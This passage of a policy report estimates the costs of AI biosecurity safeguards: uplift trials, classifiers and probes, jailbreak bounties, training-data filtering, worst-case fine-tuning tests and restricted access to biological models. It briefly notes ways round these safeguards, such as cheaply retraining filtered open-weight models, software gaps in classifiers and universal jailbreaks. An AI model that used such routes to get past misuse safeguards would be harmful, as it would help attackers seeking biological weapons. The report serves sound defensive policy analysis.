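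Measuring one more model separately would require another group of participants. For a group of about 75, the size Active Site used, participants' pay alone would come to between $234,000 and $375,000, before supplies and bench space. Adding a model therefore costs close to nothing in a study of whether current AI helps novices, but several hundred thousand dollars if the study must show whether that particular model does.

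### Sharing trials between developers

Even a rich company would find it hard to run a laboratory trial for every model. METR notes that developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during Active Site's eight weeks in the laboratory. Analysis and writing also take time, and Hong and colleagues dated their paper 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session.

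METR therefore proposes shared trials about twice a year, each covering several models and separate from any company's release schedule. Between trials, developers would keep running benchmarks on every new model and use the latest trial to judge what the scores mean in practice. Companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them.

Developers could save a lot by sharing trials. Two trials a year at $1.9 million each cost $3.8 million. If developers split that equally across 20 models, they pay $190,000 per model. The cost per model is $380,000 with ten models and $760,000 with five.

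The $190,000 figure depends on letting participants in each trial choose among about ten models. Giving each model its own group, with one control group shared by all ten, would require about 825 participants per trial and $2.6 million to $4.1 million to pay them. The cheaper design works well when the result is reassuring, because it reassures every developer with a model in the trial. If the trial finds that AI does help novices, it won't show for certain which model was responsible. Records of who used which model would give some indication but not proof, because participants choose models for many different reasons.

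Two trials a year may also be more than necessary. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If progress is that slow, one trial a year would be enough, and the share for each of 20 models would fall to $95,000. But Parry and colleagues point out that benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected. The same forecasters' predictions for the first trial were far too high.

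### Can a result for one model cover a weaker one?

Smaller developers would gain the most if they didn't have to enter a trial at all. If a trial finds that the strongest models available, with their safeguards off, don't meaningfully help novices, a start-up whose model is worse at biology could reasonably argue that its model wouldn't either. It would need only benchmark scores to show that its model is weaker.

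Reflection AI's Beam is an example of how this might work. It scored 48.5% on a molecular biology test, close to the 49.2% that Zhang and colleagues report for 2025 models working alone on what appears to be the same test. By that measure, Beam is about as capable as the models in Active Site's trial, so the trial's results provide some evidence about Beam too, although one test is weak evidence that the models are comparable.

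One weakness of this argument is that a model with lower benchmark scores may not be less useful in a laboratory. The Active Site trial showed that benchmark scores and laboratory usefulness can be only loosely related. A model that scores worse overall might still explain a procedure more clearly to a beginner. The comparison also has to be limited to biology, because Gupta and colleagues found that the same model helped with radiological weapons but not biological ones, and they warn that general benchmarks can't predict such differences.

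Results also go out of date even when the model hasn't changed. A RAND-led team interviewed 16 people experienced in uplift studies, and Signature Science (2026), a company that runs such studies, summarises what they said. They reported that users' skill keeps changing and that the baseline for comparison shifts. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though photographs of an experiment might have helped the model find a fault. As people get better at using the same models, they could get more help from them.

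If the strongest models do help novices, a weaker model might or might not help them, so the start-up would have to pay for its own study, add safeguards as a precaution, or show that its model is far below the level where the help begins. A shared trial could make the last option easier by also testing one or two weaker models, each with its own group of participants.

### Open-weight releases

METR limits its proposal to releases that a developer can reverse to a meaningful degree. A company that hosts its own model can release it after benchmark tests, wait for the next trial and tighten the safeguards if the result is bad. METR considers a few months of higher risk tolerable if misuse is unlikely in that time. An open-weight developer needs the trial result before release, because it can't tighten the safeguards on copies people already have.

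Waiting could be expensive. A developer that has just missed one trial might wait six months for the next, then two months for the laboratory work and longer for the analysis. A start-up that spends $500,000 a month on staff and computing would spend $4 million over those eight months, about twice the cost of a whole trial. Some of that money would go towards its next model, but competitors would be releasing their own models in the meantime.

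A developer can avoid the wait by relying on an earlier trial of stronger models. But it should then compare those models with the strongest version of its own model that an attacker could plausibly make, which requires the retraining test. Few open-weight start-ups could run that test, so it may be a bigger obstacle for them than paying their share of a trial.

### Studies of expert users

A trial that tests only novices leaves out some of the more worrying users, even if its results are reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields may also use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

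Studies of experts would cost more, partly because of pay. Prolific, which recruits people for research and AI testing, advertises up to $60 an hour for biology experts. At that rate, 153 people working 156 hours each would earn $1.4 million. At the $150 an hour assumed for experts here, the total would be $3.6 million, almost twice the cost of the whole Active Site trial. Few specialists could leave their jobs for eight weeks of half-days at either rate, so a real study would probably be shorter and smaller, and even less likely to detect a moderate effect.

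Scoring would also be harder. Active Site could check whether a novice had grown healthy cells, because the right outcome was known in advance. METR notes that success is much harder to define when experts are working on something new, and that research with dangerous uses needs closer supervision. OpenAI's experts in 2024 had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, so even for a single five-hour session they had to work at a secure site, under observation and without their phones.

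## What do ongoing misuse safeguards cost?

In the designs Anthropic has tried, a classifier that blocks dangerous biology requests adds about 1% to 36% to the computing cost of a hosted model. A small company would probably spend more on staff to build, test and monitor the classifier than on computing. Developers that publish their models' parameters have to use other safeguards. Filtering the training data is fairly cheap but gives limited protection. A thorough test of what an attacker could do with the model might cost more than $1 million.

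### How a classifier works

A company that hosts its own model can check both requests and answers, because they pass through its servers. In the first version of Anthropic's system, one classifier checked each request, another checked the answer as the model generated it, and either could stop the exchange. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

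The cost is high because the classifier is a language model and has to read every exchange. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), monitoring all traffic with a model as capable as the one it protects could double the total cost. Smaller classifiers are cheaper but less accurate. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested four sizes, which added roughly 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% to the cost, and the larger ones generally detected more.

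A probe avoids most of this expense. While a model works on a request, it produces numbers called activations. The probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score for how dangerous the exchange looks. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computing, about 0.1% in an illustrative estimate by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues.

Anthropic's newer system has two stages. The probe scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. The probe can afford to be overcautious, because a false alarm leads only to a second check and the user doesn't notice. The cost is:

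Total cost = cost of first stage + (share of exchanges passed on × cost of second stage)

Suppose the probe adds 0.1%, the larger classifier would add 25% if it read every exchange, and the probe sends it 5.5% of exchanges. The total is then about 1.5%.

### What the computing costs

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four designs that Anthropic had tried and gives each one's computing cost relative to the first version. The percentages and dollar amounts below are calculated from those ratios, assuming the first version added 23.7%.

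| Design | Extra computing | Cost on a $10 million yearly serving bill | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers (first version) | 23.7% | $2.37 million | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 35.6% | $3.56 million | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 6.6% | $660,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 0.8% | $80,000 | 0.050% |

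Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* rounds the last figure to about 1%, which would be $100,000 on the same bill.

Most of the final saving came from replacing the small classifier with a probe. The small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the larger one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it, so the pair cost 43% as much as running the larger classifier on everything. The probe costs almost nothing to run and passes on 5.5% of traffic, which lowers the total to about 5.5%, or one-eighth of what the two classifiers cost together.

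Google DeepMind found a similar saving when it built safeguards against cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model and got slightly better results than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. If the language model alone doubled the serving bill, the combination would add about 2%.

Anthropic also says that the new system refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, compared with 0.38% for the first version. The older figure is weak because it represents about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. When Cunningham, Wei and colleagues measured their own version of the old system on real traffic, it refused only 0.073%. Compared with that rate, refusals fell by about a third, while Anthropic reports a fall of 87%.

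Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a higher figure in January 2026, the same month as the 1% figure. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers account for close to 5% of total inference costs (the cost of running the models) for some of the company's models. That would be nearly $500,000 of a $10 million inference bill.

Both figures could be right. The 1% estimate is for traffic on Claude Opus 4, a large and expensive model. The second-stage classifier costs about the same to run whichever model it protects, so the same system would add nearly 5% on a model that costs a fifth as much. When Amodei wrote, some of Anthropic's models may still have been using the older two-stage design, which adds about 6.6%. He may also have been counting classifiers for other dangers.

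If the first explanation is correct, smaller developers should budget for more than 1%, because their models are usually cheaper to run. They could use a smaller second-stage classifier, but it would probably make more mistakes.

### Building and testing a classifier

The percentages don't include the work of creating the system. The paper on Anthropic's newest classifiers has 29 authors, 14 of whom worked on the software infrastructure. They probably didn't all work on it full-time, and a company copying a published design would need fewer people than the one that invented it. But it would still need someone to connect the classifier to the model, keep it running and update it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that software bugs could open gaps in the protection even when the classifier worked well.

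The training data is cheaper. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used about 70,000 prompts, half harmless and half seeking information about biological weapons. Other AI models wrote the prompts from a set of rules about what to allow. If each prompt took 1,000 tokens at GPT-5.5's price, generating them all would cost $2,100. Biologists would also need to help write the rules and check a sample of the results, and their time would cost more than the tokens.

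Anthropic has published the hours that outsiders spent attacking its classifiers, along with some of the payments:

- In a two-month bug bounty, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype. The top prize was $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on every test question, and nobody won it.
- In a week-long public demonstration in February 2025, 339 of the more successful participants spent about 3,700 hours. Anthropic paid $55,000 to four winners.
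- Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system. Across Anthropic's recent bounty programmes, the top payments ranged from $25,000 to $35,000.

Bounties are cheap because the company pays only for successful attacks. In the public demonstration, the prizes came to about $15 an hour for 3,700 hours of work, which would have cost $370,000 at $100 an hour. The company also has to supply the computing. The people who tried the demonstration held more than 800,000 chats in total, which would cost more than $80,000 at ten cents each. An unknown start-up might also attract fewer skilled attackers and have to pay some of them by the hour.

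The estimates below are for a developer that copies the two-stage design. They use the hourly rates assumed earlier, $100 for engineers and $150 for biologists.

| One-off item | Lean version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | One person for six months: $100,000 | Four people for a year: $800,000 |
| Training data and biologists | 120 hours plus computing: $20,000 | 600 hours plus computing: $98,000 |
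| Red-teaming | 300 hours at $100: $30,000 | 1,736 hours at $100, plus a $35,000 bounty: $209,000 |
| **Total** | **$150,000** | **$1.1 million** |

Even the lean version costs as much as the middle estimate for a basic package of tests. Some of the work also recurs with each new model. A probe reads only one model's activations, so the developer has to train a new probe and should test the combined system again.

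### Reviewing flagged requests

A classifier can block a request without human help, but staff may need to review blocked requests to find people who keep trying and to correct mistakes. Suppose the $10 million serving bill covers 100 million requests a year. If the classifier flags 0.05% of them, staff have 50,000 flags to review. At five minutes each and $100 an hour, the review costs about $417,000, four times as much as the classifier's computing. If the classifier flagged 0.38%, reviewing every case would cost $3.2 million.

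Few companies would pay people to read every flag. Software could group the flags by account, and staff could then read one in ten for about $42,000. This would save money but make it easier to miss someone who spreads requests over many accounts. Accuracy also affects costs, because each false alarm annoys a customer and may take up a reviewer's time.

All these running costs would be a tenth as large for a start-up with a $1 million serving bill and ten million requests. Computing for the classifier, at 1% of that bill, would cost $10,000 a year, but the lean version would still cost $150,000 to build, 15 times as much. The share of computing that large companies report is therefore a poor guide to what a small company would pay.

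### Can a smaller developer rent or reuse one?

A start-up could avoid some of the building cost by paying for another company's model to serve as the second stage. If each of the 100 million requests in the example involves 10,000 tokens, including the answer, having GPT-5.5 read them all at its list price would cost $5 million a year. If a probe forwarded only 5.5% of them, the cost would fall to $275,000, plus a little for the model's verdicts. That is more than the 1% or so that Anthropic pays to run its own classifier, but the start-up wouldn't have to train a large classifier.

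Renting has other drawbacks. The start-up would have to send some of its customers' conversations to another company, perhaps a competitor, and customers with confidential research might object. The rented model might also refuse to process dangerous material, or its owner might change it without warning. An open-weight model on the start-up's own servers would avoid these problems, though the start-up would probably need to train it for the task.

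The start-up would still need its own probe, because a probe trained on one model's activations doesn't work on another's. It could reuse the training data if a larger developer shared it. Otherwise it would need about 35,000 dangerous prompts, and a commercial model with good biology safeguards would probably refuse to write them. Anthropic can use its own models without those safeguards, so a start-up may find the method harder to copy than it would expect from the low token price.

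### Wrongly refused biology questions

Refusals are not spread evenly, so when the average refusal rate is 0.05%, the rate for biology requests can be much higher. If 1% of requests concern biology and all the refusals fall on them, the classifier blocks 5% of biology requests. A scientist who uses the model all day would run into refusals often.

Anthropic accepted a much higher rate when it launched Claude Fable 5. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that the company at first blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company expected this to frustrate legitimate users but thought the possible harm from misuse was too great. Rerouting these questions let Anthropic sell the model to customers outside biology while it improved the classifier. It later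 loosened the safeguards.

A company can limit its losses from blocked questions by passing them to an older model, so that the customer still gets an answer and the company still gets paid. A start-up with only one good model can't do this. Safeguards also create work for customers. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* advises businesses that build on the model to write software that detects a blocked request, retries it with Claude Sonnet 4 and records the incident for review. A large customer might do this for a leading model but be less willing to do it for a start-up's.

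No published figure shows how much business these refusals cost Anthropic. In a hypothetical example, a start-up earns $20 million a year, 10% of it from biology customers, and loses a fifth of those customers because of refusals. It would lose $400,000 a year, four times the cost of running the classifier at 1%. A company with the same revenue that sells only to biologists would lose $4 million at the same rate. It would have a strong reason to check its customers and give approved laboratories fewer restrictions, but the checking also takes staff time.

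### The incentive to drop classifiers

Amodei describes classifiers as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by removing its own classifier but all are worse off if every company does so. A company that removes its classifier saves up to 5% of its running costs and can lower its prices, which would put pressure on competitors to remove theirs too. If a biological attack followed, most of the harm would fall on people who are neither the company's customers nor its owners. Amodei noted in January 2026 that some companies had never installed classifiers and that nothing required the others to keep them.

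The saving on computing seems too small to start such a race now. If a classifier adds 1% to a $10 million computing bill, removing it saves $100,000, and a company might well pay that much to avoid being linked to an attack. Refusals give developers a stronger reason to remove the classifier, because a developer without one could advertise a model that answers every biology question. In the example above, it could win customers worth four times the classifier's computing cost.

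Small developers feel this pressure more than large ones. They have less revenue to cover the cost of building a classifier, and they may need to win customers from companies with better models. But an attacker would usually prefer the most capable model available, so dropping the classifier from a weak model does less damage. Amodei's company would benefit if its competitors had to pay for safeguards it already has, although that doesn't make his argument wrong.

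He thinks voluntary standards and outside checks could help, but that governments may eventually have to act, starting with rules that make companies disclose what they do. Disclosure would at least let customers and the public see which companies had removed a classifier. It would do less about the competition for biology customers, some of whom might choose a company because it refuses fewer requests.

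### Filtering the training data of open-weight models

A classifier can't protect copies of an open-weight model, but the developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing documents from its training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They searched every document for a list of biological terms and used a small classifier to choose which documents to remove from those containing at least two. This kept the cost down because more than 90% of documents never reached the classifier. The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats and about as well as before on general tests. They also resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with earlier safeguards.

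In the most thorough version, filtering took 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training the model. About 70% of those operations went into building the filter, mainly into having a larger model write training examples for it. A developer that reused the finished filter would need only about 0.25%. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models, so others can reuse at least part of the work.

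Filtering should take an even smaller share of training compute for larger models. Both training and filtering need more compute as the amount of text grows, but only training needs more as the number of parameters grows. For a 69-billion-parameter model trained on the same text, applying the filter would take about 0.025% of the training compute.

Filtering looks much more expensive when measured by machine rental. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run occupied 80 high-end chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is about 18% of the 15,632 used to train one model. At $4 per chip-hour, filtering would cost about $11,500 and training about $62,500. The two measures probably differ so much because the word search runs on ordinary processors while the expensive chips sit idle, and because the small classifier doesn't use those chips fully.

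O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens, but a start-up might use 20 trillion. Filtering that many at the same speed on the same chips would cost about $420,000. If the start-up instead ran the word search on cheap processors and used the expensive chips as efficiently as in training, the expensive chips would cost about $6,000. A competent team should get much closer to the lower figure, but that would take engineering time.

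Developing a new filter costs more than applying an existing one, because fully testing it requires training models with and without it. O'Brien and colleagues did all their main training runs under a $476,000 computing contract. Most start-ups couldn't justify spending that much on a safeguard, so they depend on published research.

A newer method removes individual words instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested it in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. A small classifier could do the filtering with a small fraction of the computing used for training. Removing words reduced their largest model's medical knowledge as much as cutting its training computing by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing documents. The effect grew with model size, but the largest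 model had only 1.8 billion parameters, so how well the method would work on a model near the frontier is uncertain.

Filtering can also remove too little to matter, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI reused its existing filters and roughly halved the amount of material from several biology datasets, which probably cost little. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that gpt-oss still did about as well on biology tests as a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction.

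The effect of a good filter also doesn't last once other people have the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that restoring the ability that filtering had removed cost about $80 of computing even for their largest model, given the right data and skills. Filtering may still stop a novice who wouldn't know how to retrain a model, but it can't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. It also permanently limits honest users, because a vaccine researcher can't apply to have the missing knowledge restored.

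### Worst-case testing before release

In OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues retrained the model to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million. They don't say how much OpenAI itself spent.

The retrained model scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and o3 was below the level OpenAI considers high-risk. The two models performed about equally on four more benchmarks run by SecureBio. OpenAI also tested existing open models from other companies, and on most of its biology tests at least one of them matched or came close to gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the high-risk level.

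A start-up would have to buy or build much of what OpenAI already had, and a $1 million test would take a tenth of the $10 million budget assumed for an open-weight start-up. A smaller test, with two engineers working for a month and using 5,000 chip-hours at $4 each, would cost about $52,000, plus a few hundred dollars to run existing benchmarks on the result.

The cheaper test shows what a modestly funded attacker could do, which may be enough for a weak model, but it reveals little about what an attacker with 50 times as much computing power could do. The developer also has to pay for the test before it earns anything from the model, and may learn that it shouldn't publish the model. A company that hosts its model risks less, because it can add a classifier and release the model even after a bad result.

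### Restricted access to biological AI models

Biological AI models are often small, and their developers usually publish the parameters. Removing viral sequences from the training data probably costs little, because public databases label sequences by species. The developers of two well-known models, Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3, removed them. But as with language models, others can retrain a published model on the missing data.

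Developers can instead keep the model on a server and let only approved people use it. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, calls the cost "prohibitive" for the academic groups that develop most of these models. They would have to pay for servers, build and maintain the software that gives users access, and check who the users are. Research grants would probably not cover the extra work, and scientists have no particular skill in judging whether a user is trustworthy.

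Rivera gives no dollar figure. One high-end chip running all year at $4 an hour would cost $35,000, and a popular model would need more chips. Building the system would take an engineer three months and cost $50,000. Maintenance and user checks would take a quarter of one person's time and cost another $50,000 a year. With one chip, the total would be about $135,000 in the first year and $85,000 a year after that.

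These sums are small for a company but hard for a laboratory to fund. Rivera reports that RFdiffusion, a model that designs new proteins, took about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. That much computing costs about $700 at the prices and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, and a year's hosting on one chip would cost 50 times as much. The comparison leaves out researchers' salaries and failed experiments, which make up most of the cost of developing such a model. A laboratory can often pay for those from a research grant, but the grant ends with the project, and the hosting bill continues for as long as people use the model.

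Restricted access also burdens other scientists, who can't adapt the model to their own problem or combine it freely with other software. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules, it withheld the code and limited users to ten submissions a day. Critics warned that other groups would waste time and money rebuilding it, as had already happened with an earlier version.

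Rivera concludes that restricted access isn't justified for today's biological models, partly because experts haven't agreed on which abilities are dangerous enough to require it. If a future model did need restrictions, Rivera proposes that the US Department of Energy's national laboratories host it. NTI's framework, described earlier, is more favourable to restricting access.

Developers could also save money by sharing user checks. Rivera praises a system that the US National Institutes of Health uses for sensitive medical data, in which researchers pass screening and training once and can then start new projects without applying again. If the developers of many biological models accepted the same approval, a small developer wouldn't have to investigate each user itself.

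## How large are these costs beside a training budget?

Basic biosecurity testing costs $150,000 at the middle estimate. For a developer with a $1 million training budget, that is about 13% of combined spending on training and biosecurity. The share is 1.5% with a $10 million training budget and 0.015% with a $1 billion budget. A full programme, with the developer's own laboratory trial and a well-tested classifier, would be about a quarter of combined spending for the developer with the $10 million budget. These shares can change severalfold depending on which expenses count as training.

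### The Future Society's 2023 estimate

In December 2023, EU negotiators were still debating how strictly the AI Act should regulate general-purpose models. The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, estimated in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) that complying with the strictest draft would cost 1.34% of the investment in a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and 0.07% for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. It called these costs "negligible" and wanted stricter rules than the negotiators were considering.

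Its bill for a 10²⁴ FLOP model had three parts:

| Item | Cost | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | Five people for three months at San Francisco salaries |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | Ten expert days at $3,000 each, a €30,000 fee, staff to support the evaluators, and a 10% chance of having to repeat it |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | European Commission estimates for high-risk AI systems |
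| **Total** | **€824,000** | |

The investment for a model of this size was €60.7 million, and the €824,000 compliance cost is 1.34% of the combined total. For larger models, The Future Society assumed that internal evaluation takes a third longer with each tenfold increase in computing, and that the largest models need longer outside evaluations and usually have to repeat them. Most of the compliance cost is still fixed, so it rises only to €1.4 million at 10²⁶ FLOP. The investment rises 33-fold to almost €2 billion, so compliance makes up a much smaller share of the total.

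### Testing the estimate

Some of the cost assumptions were high. The Future Society noted that San Francisco salaries are usually two to three times European ones. The rate of $3,000 a day is $375 an hour, well above the $250 assumed earlier for the most expensive experts.

But the €824,000 covers evaluation for every kind of risk, not just biological risk, and 44% of it pays for documentation and quality management. It also covers only the extra work that the law would create, so The Future Society left out the red-teaming that companies such as OpenAI already did. A start-up without a red team would have to pay for that too. The estimate includes no uplift study or classifier. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million, more than twice the entire estimate.

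The investment figure is a bigger problem. About two thirds of it, €41.4 million, is one year's wages. The Future Society halved OpenAI's reported staff costs for 2022, assuming that half the staff worked on GPT-4, and used the result for models of every size. The estimate therefore gives a developer whose model used a twentieth of GPT-4's computing the same wage bill as OpenAI had for GPT-4.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in 2024 that research staff made up 29–49% of the cost of developing frontier models. If that range held at 10²⁴ FLOP, The Future Society's hardware and energy figures would imply an investment of €27–38 million, of which compliance would make up 2–3%.

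The rest of the investment, about €19 million, is almost all hardware. The Future Society assumed that a developer would buy its chips and did not count their value afterwards. It argued that cloud companies often had no clusters for rent that were large enough for such models. But at least some developers now rent all their computing power. MiniMax, a Chinese company that makes language and video models, uses only cloud services for its research computing, according to Denain and Wu's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026).

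The investment looks very large if the hardware is bought for a single model. The Future Society's total for a 10²⁵ FLOP model was €234 million, whereas the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* puts the cost of training one at tens of millions of euros.

Recent models allow a better test. By a common approximation, training takes six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token of text. That puts Olmo 3 32B, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), at about 10²⁴ FLOP and Trinity Large, from the American start-up Arcee AI, at about 1.3 × 10²⁴. Arcee, quoted in the newsletter Interconnects, says it spent $20 million on Trinity Large and the three smaller models that led up to it, including computing, salaries, data and storage.

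At the exchange rate The Future Society used, €824,000 is about $890,000. That would be about 4% of Arcee's combined spending, three times the published share for a model of this size. For a developer with a total budget of €4 million, the same amount would be about 17%.

### The cost-share formula

The same calculation works for any cost and any budget. If F is the fixed cost of biosecurity work and B is the training budget, then:

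Share = F / (F + B)

The share cannot exceed 100%, because F is also in the denominator. For example, a $3 million programme on top of a $1 million training budget is 75% of combined spending, although it is three times the training budget.

Rearranging the formula gives the budget at which a cost takes up a chosen share, s:

B = F × (1 − s) / s

One $1.9 million trial corresponds to a 5% share at a training budget of $36 million and a 1% share at $188 million. For the $150,000 basic package, the budgets are $2.9 million and $15 million. If developers should spend no more than 1%, only those with training budgets of at least $188 million could pay for a trial alone.

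### What counts as the budget?

People can make biosecurity costs look large by comparing them with the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model, or small by comparing them with total investment or a large company's yearly revenue. Ai2's unusually detailed published records for Olmo 3 show how much the choice of comparison matters.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips at $2 per chip-hour. That covers applying a finished training recipe, but little of the research that produced it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts all the computing behind the Olmo 3 family, which also includes a 7-billion-parameter model. The total was 8.34 million chip-hours, or $16.7 million at the same $2 rate. Experiments, failed runs and other development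 work took up 82.2% of those hours.

Neither figure includes salaries. *Olmo 3* has more than 60 authors. If their work equaled that of 30 full-time employees for a year at $200,000 each, salaries would add $6 million.

| What counts as the budget | Olmo 3 | Share for basic testing ($150,000) | Share for one trial ($1.9 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run of the larger model | $2.75 million | 5.2% | 41% |
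| All training and development computing | $16.7 million | 0.9% | 10% |
| That computing plus assumed staff costs | $22.7 million | 0.7% | 8% |

Even the last row's $16.7 million is incomplete, because it excludes about 4.9 million chip-hours that Ai2 used on the Frontier supercomputer to generate training data. Free computing from a government or sponsor can make a developer's budget look smaller than the resources behind its model.

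Other developers also spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing budget of about $5 billion in 2024. They estimate 12.3% for Z.ai, another Chinese developer, and 22.6% for MiniMax. Both Chinese companies disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs from model size, chip efficiency and rental prices, so the percentages are uncertain.

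*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that training the final versions of Moshi, a speech model, took less than 4% of the project's computing, while ordinary evaluation, unrelated to biosecurity, took 7.2%. Evaluation therefore used more than 1.8 times as much computing as final training, but was still a modest part of the whole project.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that training cost estimates based on cloud rental prices are, on average, about twice as high as those based on owning the hardware. A developer that owns its chips may therefore spend less on training than rental prices suggest, which would make its biosecurity costs larger relative to its training budget.

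Denain and Wu raise the possibility that a company that learns from the leaders' results could skip many of their experiments and train a similar model for much less. MiniMax's high share for final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it. If smaller developers do save money this way, biosecurity will take up more of their spending, because a laboratory trial costs the same regardless of how much they spent on training. They might avoid that cost by relying on a trial of stronger models.

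Revenue is a reasonable measure of what an established company can afford. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). A $1.9 million trial would have been less than 0.02% of that quarter's revenue. But a start-up may have almost no revenue when it trains its first large model, and an academic group may never have any.

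For a start-up, the money it has raised is a more informative comparison. Arcee's $20 million was roughly half the venture capital it had ever raised, according to The Decoder. With no other spending or income, it would have had about $20 million left, and a trial would have cost nearly a tenth of that. Arcee wrote in its account of the project that it didn't have "infinite retries".

A trial's cost can instead look too small when compared with a grant. In 2025 Ai2 won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026). One trial would cost about 1.2% of that amount, but the money is for building AI infrastructure for science, and Ai2 presumably can't divert it freely to a biosecurity trial.

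For most purposes, the fairest comparison is with the total cost of the research, staff and computing that went into one model. A developer deciding whether to build a model has to pay for all of these, not just the final training run. The four illustrative budgets therefore include them all.

### What training costs now

Few developers publish that full figure. Arcee's $20 million comes closest, and the other disclosures from smaller developers need adjusting before anyone compares them.

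| Developer | What the figure covers | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Final run of Olmo 3 32B | $2.75 million | Reported, at an assumed rental price |
| Ai2 | All training and development computing for Olmo 3 | $16.7 million | Calculated from reported chip-hours |
| Arcee AI | Four models over six months, including salaries | $20 million | Reported |
| MiniMax | Research computing, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Reported |
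| Z.ai | Research computing, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Reported |

The MiniMax and Z.ai figures exclude staff costs, and each covers a year's work on several models. If MiniMax produced four main models that year (a number invented for illustration), the average would be about $35 million per model before salaries. DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for its V3 model, which Ettinger and colleagues cite as an example of the usual practice, covers only chip-hours at market rates.

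The assumed budgets of $10 million and $100 million for the two kinds of start-up are therefore plausible. Arcee's budget falls between them, closer to $10 million.

The most expensive single training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to Epoch AI estimates up to July 2026 that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. If a final run costs $300 million and takes 9.6% of research computing, as OpenAI's did in 2024, total research computing costs about $3.1 billion. The $1 billion assumed for a frontier developer may therefore be too low, in which case the real shares at the frontier are even smaller.

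Company totals are larger, but they include the cost of serving customers. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026. Outsiders can't easily work out a training budget from these totals. When Epoch AI broke down the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, it couldn't separate Anthropic's staff expenses from the rest.

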